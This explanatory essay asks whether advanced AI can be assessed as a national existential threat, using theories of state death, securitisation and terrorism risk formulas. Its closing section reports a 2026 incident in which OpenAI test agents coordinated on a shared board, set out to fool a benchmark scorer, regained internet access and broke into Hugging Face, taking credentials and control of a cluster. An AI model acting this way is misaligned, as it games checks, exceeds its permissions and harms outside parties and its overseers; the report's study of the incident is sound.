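# Whether advanced AI can be assessed as a national existential threat

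## What it means for a threat to be existential for a state

An existential threat to a state is one that could permanently end its independence or governing order, or wipe out its population. Foreign conquest and nuclear war are the familiar candidates. In recent years some researchers, officials and companies have added advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or outdo skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work, but others disagree that it is an existential threat.

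*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the fear that machines could endanger people back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. It follows that fear through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2002 that people might give the first superintelligent system a mistaken goal and that it might annihilate humanity in pursuing it. These writers were concerned with humanity as a whole. Whether AI could end a particular state is a different question, and evidence on one often does little to answer the other.

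### Four things that can end

People use the word "existential" for threats to at least four different things. The first is a state's legal independence, its standing as a separate country that makes its own treaties and fights its own wars. The second is its constitutional order, the way it governs itself, which a coup or revolution can destroy without changing the country's borders or its seat at the United Nations. The third is its population, and the fourth is humanity as a whole.

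A state can continue to exist after losing control of its own government. When Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, it installed a puppet government but claimed hardly any territory, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022).

Human extinction would end every state, but a state can also end while nearly everyone in it survives under another state's rule. So a convincing argument that AI will not wipe out humanity does not rule out AI ending a particular state.

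Wider definitions of existential risk include catastrophes that a state could survive. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the term for both human extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Of the outcomes these definitions include, only extinction guarantees the end of every state. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could also count as an existential catastrophe under either definition, but the state that ran it would survive and might be stronger than ever.

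### How states have died

Scholars of international relations often assume that survival is a state's main goal, but nobody had systematically studied how often or why states fail to survive until Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004). She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Conquest is the obvious way this happens, but in an interview for Defense One's *Arming Ukraine and ‘The Return of Conquest?’* (2022), she pointed out that some states die without violence and with the consent of people inside them. She gave the example of Czechoslovakia, which split into two countries after the Cold War.

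The historical toll is higher than most people would guess. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal, in *State Death*, her book on the subject. Between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, which comes to about 43 over the period, and about a quarter of all states died violently at one point or another. The world then had roughly a third as many states as it has now. If that means about 65, the average state ran a chance of disappearing of around half of one per cent a year. (That last figure is a rough calculation from Fazal's numbers and does not appear in her work.)

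Fazal tested the causes of state death with event history analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland lay between Austria, Prussia and Russia, which had divided all of it among themselves by 1795. Diplomatic standing also mattered. African and Asian states that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers died more often than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Military and economic power were only weakly related to survival.

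After 1945, violent state death nearly stopped. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against territorial conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then enforced. She also mentions nuclear weapons, the stand-off between two superpowers, and trade that gave countries access to others' resources without war. The political scientist Douglas Lemke tests the claim about the norm in his chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025). However much the norm contributed, it is under strain. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) described it as a pillar that is "now crumbling".

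The base rate for the end of states was about half of one per cent a year in the period before 1945 and has been close to zero since, but neither period included anything like advanced AI.

Fazal's definition is also hard to apply to technology because it requires another state to take control. She would not count a state death if a government collapsed and nobody replaced it, or if it lost control of its affairs to a company or a set of AI systems. In *How States Die*, Lemke uses a broader definition, under which a state exists wherever a set of state-like political entities controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise them. He counts Somalia in 1991 as a death although no neighbour annexed it. An assessment of AI would need a definition closer to Lemke's, because one way AI might end a state is through internal collapse.

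Permanence is also hard to judge. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of which ones did. Even a temporary death can be terrible for the people who live through it. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012), which shares Fazal's definition, lists forced migration, regional instability and famine among the consequences.

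### What the word does in politics

Fazal and Lemke treat the end of a state as an event that researchers can date and count. The Copenhagen School instead studies what happens when somebody announces that such an end is near. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this approach in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, then asked how people come to treat an issue as an urgent matter of life and death in any of five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. They called this process securitisation.

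In outline, securitisation begins when someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The theory calls the threatened thing the referent object, which might be the state, the nation's identity or the climate. According to a summary at E-International Relations, a website on world politics, the speaker also presents the threat as one that needs immediate action and extraordinary measures. If an audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and the government can do things that voters, courts or parliament would normally resist. Philosophers call such a declaration a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book's comparisons to betting, giving a promise and naming a ship.

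Securitisation theory offers no way to find out whether AI could end a state. In the theory, an issue becomes an existential threat when people successfully present it as one, and E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* calls the practice "self-referential" for that reason. But a large asteroid on course for the Earth would be dangerous even if nobody called it a threat. The theory does give a reason to look at who is speaking. A ministry has a motive to use the word "existential" if it wants emergency powers, and to avoid it if it wants to protect a domestic industry from regulation.

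### Four cases

Four cases, none of them about AI, show how much depends on which object an assessor has in mind.

| Case | Legal independence | Constitutional order | Population | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, 1940 | Ended; restored in 1991 | Ended | Survived, under repression | Not at stake |
| Large nuclear war | Could end | Could end | Could largely perish | At stake in the worst scenarios |
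| Sea-level rise for an atoll state | Unsettled in law | Might continue abroad | Could survive by moving | Not at stake |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001, for the United States | Intact | Intact | Nearly 3,000 people died | Not at stake |

The Baltic annexation looks like the clearest of the four cases. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union obtained treaties that allowed it to place military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and in 1940 it absorbed all three countries, but their legal status remained in dispute. After Japan seized part of China in 1931, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson had announced that the United States would not recognise territory taken by force, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2022). President Franklin Roosevelt was later willing to delay an alliance with Moscow because it demanded recognition of its hold on the Baltic states. An official in Tallinn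 in 1950 could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that Estonia was permanently dead, since all three countries regained their independence in 1991.

Nuclear war could destroy any of the four objects, depending on its scale. An exchange between two neighbours could destroy both as functioning states while most other countries carried on. Kasirzadeh lists nuclear conflict among the possible human-made sources of an existential catastrophe, but that claim concerns a much larger war. A finance minister and a philosopher could agree on every fact about a regional exchange and still disagree over whether to call it existential, because the minister is thinking of a country and the philosopher of the species.

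The atoll is the hardest case for the definitions. No other state takes over its foreign policy, so on Fazal's definition it does not die, even if the sea makes every island uninhabitable. International law treats territory, population and government as conditions of statehood. Moscoso de la Cuba, who writes about collapsed governments, asks whether a state that loses one of these remains a state. His extreme example is Somalia, where the government disappeared altogether. Somalia nevertheless kept its name, its borders and its United Nations membership, which suggests that other governments are slow to declare that a state no longer exists. A state without land would be a harder test. Its citizens might all be alive and still hold elections while living in another country.

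The attacks of 11 September fit the theory of securitisation far better than any definition of state death. The United States kept its independence, its constitution and nearly all of its people, but emergency measures followed at once. Within a week the president had signed an authorisation to use military force, and by the end of October he had signed a law that widened the government's surveillance powers. E-International Relations observes that people often describe suicide terrorism as a "global" threat although some populations have much more reason to fear it than others, and it recommends asking "Security for whom?" The wars that followed the attacks ended two other states, at least for a time. Fazal counts the occupations after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths. The invasion of Afghanistan was a direct response to the attacks, and the invasion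 of Iraq grew out of the political climate after them, although Iraq had not carried them out.

AI could contribute to the end of a state through the way governments react to it, and an assessment of direct damage alone would omit this risk.

### Threat, hazard and risk

A threat is a possible source of harm that acts with a purpose, and analysts usually judge it by its capability and intent. A hazard is a possible source of harm without a purpose, such as a volcano or an industrial accident. In the cases above, al-Qa'ida was a threat and the rising sea is a hazard. Nuclear war can come about either way, since a government might launch missiles deliberately or in response to a false alarm.

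"Risk" is the most ambiguous of the three words. Kasirzadeh finds four meanings: a possible unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. "AI is an existential risk" could have either of the first two meanings and doesn't imply a number. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent is using the third. National risk assessments often require the fourth, or something close to it.

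AI is hard to classify as either a threat or a hazard. If a hostile group uses an AI system to plan an attack, the group is the threat and the system adds to its capability. If a faulty AI system shuts down a power grid, that is a hazard. The disputed case is a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. Many who worry about such systems rely on a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Such a system would have capability and something that resembles purpose but no hostility, and it might still do great harm. An analyst who classifies it as a threat will look for intent, while one who classifies it as a hazard will look for failure rates, so their assessments may be very different.

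For threats there is a standard way to turn these ideas into a number. Willis, Morral, Kelly and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, wanted to help the US Department of Homeland Security divide its grants among cities. RAND is an American research organisation with long experience of defence work. They noticed that people who argued about "terrorism risk" were sometimes talking about how much terrorists wanted to hit a city, sometimes about how exposed its buildings were, and sometimes about how many people would die. Their formula combines all three:

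risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula, threat is the probability that somebody attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period, which requires both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack causes damage if it takes place. Consequence is the expected size of the damage if there is any. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage over the period, for example in deaths a year. Each kind of harm needs its own calculation, because adding deaths to dollars requires deciding what a death is worth, which Willis and colleagues at RAND regard as a value judgement for the public and policymakers to discuss. For a hazard, analysts can replace the probability of an attack with the probability of the event.

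In this invented example, an island state of one million people faces a possible attack on its only port. Its analysts put the chance of an attempt at 2 per cent a year, the chance that an attempt does damage at 25 per cent, and the expected deaths from a damaging attack at 400. The risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 400, or 2 expected deaths a year. The analysts then consider an attack that would kill everyone on the island. They put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 50,000 a year and the chance that it succeeds at 10 per cent. The risk is 0.00002 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, which is also 2 expected deaths a year. The formula gives the same risk for both attacks, although the first would be a national tragedy and the second would end the country.

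The arithmetic is correct, but an expected value averages over outcomes and doesn't show whether anybody is left to recover. The RAND monograph includes a related warning from the risk analyst Yacov Haimes that expected values often misrepresent the risk of rare and extreme events. Using estimates from the extreme end of the range instead is no easy remedy, because they depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The monograph also leaves out knock-on economic and other losses beyond the point of attack, although Willis and colleagues concede that these may make up most of the risk. This is a large omission for a question about national survival, because direct damage alone has seldom ended a state.

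The probability of attack is likely the most uncertain of the three terms. Engineers can study how a structure fails, and reasonable models exist for the effects of explosions and chemical releases, but estimates of a secretive group's aims are mostly guesswork. The formula also has known failures against adversaries who adapt to the defences. Willis and colleagues describe this as deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. They advise choosing policies that avoid the worst errors across many plausible futures instead of searching for a single best estimate. If that advice is sound for terrorism, which has a long historical record, it applies more strongly to advanced AI, which has no record of ending states.

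### Questions for any assessment

Two assessments of AI can contradict each other in their headlines and be compatible underneath. Four questions help to tell whether they really disagree.

An assessment of an existential threat may consider the survival of a state's independence, its constitutional order, its population or humanity, and an assessor who has one of these in mind may not address the others. Some official assessments rank dangers to a country's interests without considering survival, so a danger can rank very high in them even if it threatens the survival of none of these.

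Whether a threat is existential for a state depends partly on the time horizon. Rising seas pose almost no threat to an atoll state over the next year but may threaten its existence over the next century. For AI, the effect of the chosen horizon depends on the kind of catastrophe the assessor has in mind. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive path, in which a very capable system causes one abrupt disaster, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Assessors who look only one year ahead might record each of those smaller disruptions accurately and rate each as tolerable, but miss their cumulative effect.

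Whether a threat counts as existential for a state depends on the criterion used. A threshold based on deaths would exclude the annexation of a country whose people mostly survive. Fazal's criterion, formal control of foreign policy, would exclude the collapse of a government from within. Capability and intent are suitable criteria for an armed group but may not be for software. If an assessment does not state its criterion, readers will supply their own, based on what they already fear.

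Assessors also differ in how they treat likelihood. Some give a probability, and others give a band or a word such as "plausible". Some describe only what could happen, without judging how probable it is. Others apply a likelihood floor, a probability below which they leave a risk out. The choice matters most for existential threats. A floor might exclude the attack that would kill everyone on the invented island, which has a likelihood of 1 in 500,000 a year, although it scores the same as an attack on the port that almost any assessor would include.

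## How al-Qa'ida and ISIS are assessed, and whether terrorism can end a state

Governments have judged terrorist groups by their intent and capability for decades, which makes these groups a natural comparison for any newer threat. A recent public example, the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), describes the most serious threats to the United States, mainly over the coming year. Its judgements on al-Qa'ida and ISIS (the Islamic State) rest on seven criteria, though its terrorism pages do not list them.

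| Criterion | Judgement on al-Qa'ida and ISIS |
|---|---|
| Membership | Al-Qa'ida probably has 15,000 to 28,000 members worldwide, and ISIS 12,000 to 18,000 |
| Intent | Both still intend to attack the United States |
| Capability | Both are much weaker than at their peaks in the early 2000s (al-Qa'ida) and mid-2010s (ISIS) |
| Leadership | Al-Qa'ida has lost many key leaders and plotters, and both groups lost more in 2025 |
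| Safe haven | ISIS had lost its self-declared caliphate by 2019, but both groups exploit ungoverned territory in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia |
| Access to the target country | Since January 2026, border officials have encountered only a handful of people associated with such groups |
| Most likely attack | A lone attacker who already lives in the United States |

The agencies infer intent, which is hard to observe, from what the groups publish and whom they try to recruit. In 2025, for example, al-Qa'ida's branch in Yemen published more material calling for attacks in the West, including on senior American officials. The agencies infer capability largely from what the groups have stopped doing. In November 2015 ISIS killed 130 people in coordinated attacks around Paris, and until about then al-Qa'ida was still devising new plots against Western aviation. More recently, plotters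 who want to strike the United States have concentrated on recruiting sympathisers there online. The agencies think this is probably because counterterrorism operations have made it harder to train and send operatives, and stricter borders and screening have made it harder for them to travel.

A group might also turn to online recruitment because it is cheap, so that change alone would be weak evidence of decline. The loss of leaders and territory is further evidence of decline, though, and makes the judgement more convincing.

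Membership is a poor measure of the threat al-Qa'ida and ISIS pose to the United States. Both groups have grown over the past five years, mainly in local African conflicts, while their ability to strike the United States has fallen. The branches most likely to support plots abroad are in Yemen, South Asia and Syria. The most likely attacker may never have belonged to either group. The man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, for example, used tactics that ISIS had promoted.

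The terrorism pages contain no judgement that al-Qa'ida or ISIS could end the United States as a state. The closest passage calls the spread of Islamist ideology "a fundamental threat to freedom and foundational principles that underpin Western Civilization". It describes a threat to a way of life and gives no estimate of how likely the ideology is to overturn any Western government.

### The legal test for a foreign terrorist organisation

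American law also has a formal test, in section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. The Secretary of State may designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation after finding that it meets three criteria:

1. It is a foreign organisation.
2. It engages in terrorist activity or terrorism, or retains the capability and intent to do so.
3. Its terrorist activity or terrorism threatens the security of United States nationals or the national security of the United States.

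The second criterion uses definitions from elsewhere in American law. "Terrorist activity" covers unlawful acts such as hijacking, hostage-taking and assassination, while "terrorism" means premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents. A group that has carried out no recent attacks can still qualify if it retains the capability and intent to engage in either.

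The third criterion is broad because the statute defines national security as the national defence, foreign relations or economic interests of the United States. A group that endangers only an economic interest could therefore meet it. A designated group can ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision, but in 1999 the court ruled in a case brought by the People's Mojahedin of Iran that whether a group met the third criterion was a political judgement it could not review.

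Designating a group as a foreign terrorist organization makes it a crime to knowingly give the group material support, and requires American banks to freeze any of its funds they hold. But the test for designation sets no minimum size and doesn't require that the group be able to threaten any state's survival. In February 2025 the State Department applied it to eight drug cartels and gangs.

### The case that a strong state is safe

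The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have argued for years that terrorism is a small danger to rich countries. *Hardly Existential* (Mueller and Stewart 2010) applies criteria that regulators use for other hazards and finds the risk in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia low enough to count as "acceptable". The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes their figures in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*. Home appliances kill about 200 Americans a year, a risk similar to that from terrorism, and an American is nearly a thousand times more likely to die in an accident than in a terrorist attack. An annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 is conventionally considered close to unacceptable. Terrorist killings in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach that level, which implies an annual risk at the time of about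 1 in 3.5 million.

In a country of about 340 million people, the 1 in 100,000 threshold would be about 3,400 deaths a year, somewhat more than the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed. Even that would be far from enough to end the United States. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025, and the country's independence and constitution survived. If direct deaths are the measure, Mueller and Stewart's conclusion seems well supported.

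Their more recent *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2021) gives a still lower figure of about six people a year killed by Islamist extremist terrorists in the United States since 9/11, far fewer than drown in bathtubs. That average excludes the nearly 3,000 people who died on 11 September itself. Including them would raise it to more than 150 a year over two decades.

Mueller and Stewart also object to the cost of protection. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they put the rise in American homeland security spending since 2001 at more than $1 trillion, excluding the wars. In the journal *Homeland Security Affairs* the same year, they calculated that the extra spending would be justified only if it stopped more than four attacks a day that would each have done $100 million of damage.

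Much of the public's fear seems to have little to do with the number of deaths. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) contrasts the Oklahoma City bombing with the Chicago heat wave, both in 1995. The bombing killed 168 people, and many Americans remember where they were when it happened. About 600 people died during five days of the heat wave, but few Americans recall it.

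Some writers reject the comparison between terrorism and bathtub deaths. Mosaic's *Terrorist Attacks Are Not at All Like Household Accidents* (2017) reproduces the argument of the columnist Justin Fox, who quotes another columnist, Janan Ganesh. Ganesh thinks bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without endangering civil order, but terrorist attacks could not. Northern Ireland's experience partly supports both sides. Political violence killed nearly 500 people there in 1972, out of a population of about 1.5 million. The British government suspended Northern Ireland's parliament, but the United Kingdom was never close to ending.

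Fox's statistical point is more damaging. Household accidents are numerous and unrelated, so their yearly total is stable and past years are a good guide to the next. Terrorism deaths are harder to predict because a single attack can kill more people than decades of earlier ones. Mueller and Stewart concede something similar in *How Safe Are We?* (2016), writing that everything would have changed if attacks like those of 11 September had become routine.

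Critics also argue that deaths are low because counterterrorism works. The American agencies support this when they attribute the decline of al-Qa'ida and ISIS to military operations, border controls and shared intelligence. Low death tolls would then reflect good defences as well as weak groups, and a government that cut its defences because tolls were low might see them rise. This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not show that an undefended United States would cease to exist.

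### Overreaction, mass destruction and weak states

Mueller has long worried about overreaction by governments. He argued in *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) that alarmism can help create the damage that terrorists want but cannot inflict on their own. He and Stewart objected to the word "existential" for the same reason in *Terrorism poses no existential threat to America. We must stop pretending otherwise* (2015), warning that any defence of civil liberties is unlikely to succeed once people believe their country's existence is at stake.

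The Reichstag fire of 1933 is the standard example of a government's response to an attack destroying a constitutional order. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) cites it as the model case of would-be dictators using an attack to justify removing freedoms. The fire killed nobody, but the German government suspended civil liberties the next day, and democracy was gone within months. Germany kept its independence and nearly all of its people. Hitler was already chancellor and the republic had been in crisis for years, so the fire is better evidence that an attack can end a weakened constitutional order than that it can end a stable one.

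Foreign governments can overreact too. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2014) considers a world in which powerful countries intervene more or less freely in states that cannot or will not suppress terrorists. Trusteeships, or some other form of colonialism, would become legitimate again. A weak state might then lose its independence because of a terrorist group on its soil, even if the group did not want to destroy it.

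People who object to judging terrorism by past death tolls usually point to weapons of mass destruction. A single nuclear explosion in a large city could kill more people than all terrorist attacks in history. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that such an attack on New York would be catastrophic, but they do not think it would threaten humanity, except perhaps through a long chain of further consequences. Losing one city would almost certainly not end the United States as a state, but it could end a city-state.

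Terrorist groups can seize and govern territory in weak states. A decade ago ISIS controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria, where it collected taxes and ran courts. Neither country lost its legal independence, so neither died by Fazal's definition. Lemke's broader definition does not depend on recognition, so under it ISIS's caliphate was arguably a state itself, which died by 2019.

In December 2024 a different group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which grew out of al-Qa'ida's Syrian branch, overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The United States still listed it as a foreign terrorist organisation at the time and removed it from the list the following July. So an organisation that met the legal test has ended a state's governing order. It did so as an army, against a government weakened by thirteen years of civil war, and Syria kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. Terrorist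 attacks alone have no record of ending the governing order of a strong state.

### Existential terrorism

Kallenborn and Ackerman ask whether terrorists could destroy humanity. They define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might, intentionally or not, cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Their main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to start an apocalyptic war. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device to cause earthquakes, but its capability fell far short of its ambition. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

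Few terrorist groups would want human extinction, since most have a cause that depends on people surviving. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that could lead someone to want it: that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, that nature would be better off without people, and that ending human life is the surest way to end suffering. Some of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly hold such views. But one person would find it very hard to carry out the attacks, and a group would need several people who shared that aim.

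In a direct attack, terrorists would use a weapon of their own. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered pathogens are the only existing weapons that a small group could plausibly produce and that might threaten humanity. The natural and technical barriers are high, and experts disagree about how quickly biotechnology is lowering them. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at every intellectual task. They put the immediate risk at zero because nobody had built one when they wrote, but expected it to rise as soon as somebody did.

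An indirect attack would use states' weapons against humanity. No terrorist group could plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to carry out such an attack alone, but it might try to provoke a war between countries that have them. This plan would be unreliable even for a capable group, because it would depend on leaders reacting in a particular way during an already tense crisis.

Spoilers, which are attacks that defeat a defence against some other catastrophe, need much less skill. If a large asteroid were heading for the Earth and space agencies had one chance to deflect it, saboteurs could doom humanity by delaying the launch, without harming anyone directly. But an attack on the same launch site in any other year would not have that effect, and governments can reconvene a climate summit that terrorists disrupt. Kallenborn and Ackerman also include systemic harm, which is unintended. After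 an attack with a pathogen, for instance, governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists could not respond to a later pandemic.

They judge the overall likelihood of existential harm from terrorism to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but give no numerical probability. Direct and indirect attacks are unlikely because they demand knowledge and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor. Spoilers and systemic harm may need only modest capability, but they lead to disaster only in rare circumstances. They call this comparison preliminary and expect new technology could lower the barriers.

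These judgements concern humanity, but a single country can be much easier to end. Their shorter article, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, gives the example of a nationalist group that wrecks a peace agreement between two nuclear powers because it dislikes the terms. Humanity would probably survive the resulting war, but one of the two countries might not. The group would not need an apocalyptic motive or an unusual weapon to cause this.

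### Cox's objection to the risk formula

All of these estimates depend on what an attacker chooses to do, which is a problem for the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, pointed out that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. An intelligent attacker looks for weak buildings, so the probability of an attack depends on vulnerability, whereas weak buildings do not make an earthquake more likely.

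In an invented example, a country has two ports, North and South. Its analysts expect a 10 per cent chance each year that a group will attack one of them. They have no reason to think either port is the more likely target, so they assign 5 per cent to each. Each port's vulnerability, the chance that an attempted attack does damage, is 50 per cent, and a damaging attack would kill 400 people. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 400, or 10 expected deaths a year for each port and 20 in all. The government can afford to reduce vulnerability either to 10 per cent at North alone or to 30 per cent at both ports.

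| Choice | Expected deaths a year if the threat to each port stays at 5% | Expected deaths a year if the group picks the weaker port |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 20 | 20 |
| Protect North only | 12 | 20 |
| Protect both | 12 | 12 |

If the threats are fixed, the two ways of spending the money look equally good. But if the group can see the new defences at North, it will go to South instead, and the government will have spent its whole budget without saving anyone. The risk at South becomes 0.10 × 0.5 × 400, or 20 deaths a year.

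According to *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, better protection for officials and soldiers has led terrorists to increasingly prefer places such as schools, bars and transport hubs. Al-Qa'ida and ISIS seem to have made the same kind of adjustment when they turned from trained operatives to online recruits.

Keeping the defences secret does not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender does not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with 60 per cent. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 by defending heavily against the right plan, or 800,000 by defending lightly against both. An analyst who assumes that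 the attacker will choose B expects a heavy defence against B to save 540,000 lives on average and a light defence against both plans to save 480,000, and so recommends the heavy defence.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. The heavy defence against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but the light defence now saves 576,000 because it also helps when the attacker tries A. The analyst's recommendation was therefore wrong, even though the probabilities were accurate.

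Barry Ezell, a risk analyst, defended the formula by arguing that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that the omitted correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of targets. Their argument seems stronger. The formula may still be adequate for a rough first assessment, particularly where the attacker has few options and little information, but it is a poor way to decide which target to defend.

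The National Research Council agreed with Cox on the central point. It concluded that risk is still a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but that analysts cannot simply multiply the three when an adversary responds to the defences. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security explore models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, but said fully developed versions were not yet ready for realistically complex problems. Its review also quotes a 2009 conclusion by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never occurred.

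## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack judged by the criteria for terrorist groups

People often confuse the claim that terrorists may use AI systems with the claim that analysts might assess AI systems themselves as they would a hostile organisation. Existing methods can easily handle the first claim, because an analyst need only ask how much an AI system adds to a group's capability. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, expects attackers to copy what its own systems did in July 2026. In a technical report published that August, it called deliberate attacks by groups of AI agents "a credible near-term threat" to companies.

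For a long time, there was little evidence with which to test the claim that AI systems might resemble a hostile organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. According to OpenAI, it was the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

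### What the agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Its three researchers work at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. They drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates in scope, agreed the questions with the researchers and could remove non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

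The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards that its customers' agents have. Each agent was meant to work alone.

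About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board. Within hours they had worked out a shortcut to the flags, but they had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they set out to fool it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

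| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected system, which also erases the earlier board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain access to the internet |
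| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model involved |

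The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of its services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to concern ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also took over a computing environment belonging to another company's customer, and by 19 July agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. No account of the attack mentions any injury.

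### Numbers, organisation and capability

The attack involved seven hundred agents, far fewer than the members of ISIS, who number at least 12,000. But size is an even poorer measure of strength for AI agents than for terrorist groups, because OpenAI could have doubled the number of agents by launching more copies. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

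How readily a copy joined is a more useful measure. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already on the board before the attack took off, and over 90 per cent of them soon took part. But if "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. Agents with hopeless tasks were much more likely to look for the board, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

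The agents were better organised than programs acting separately. One inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Agents could veto each other's plans, and a few began to sign messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. These arrangements often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

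Analysts of al-Qa'ida treat the loss of leaders as evidence of decline. The eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack had all stopped by early 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so it isn't clear that the group depended on its leaders.

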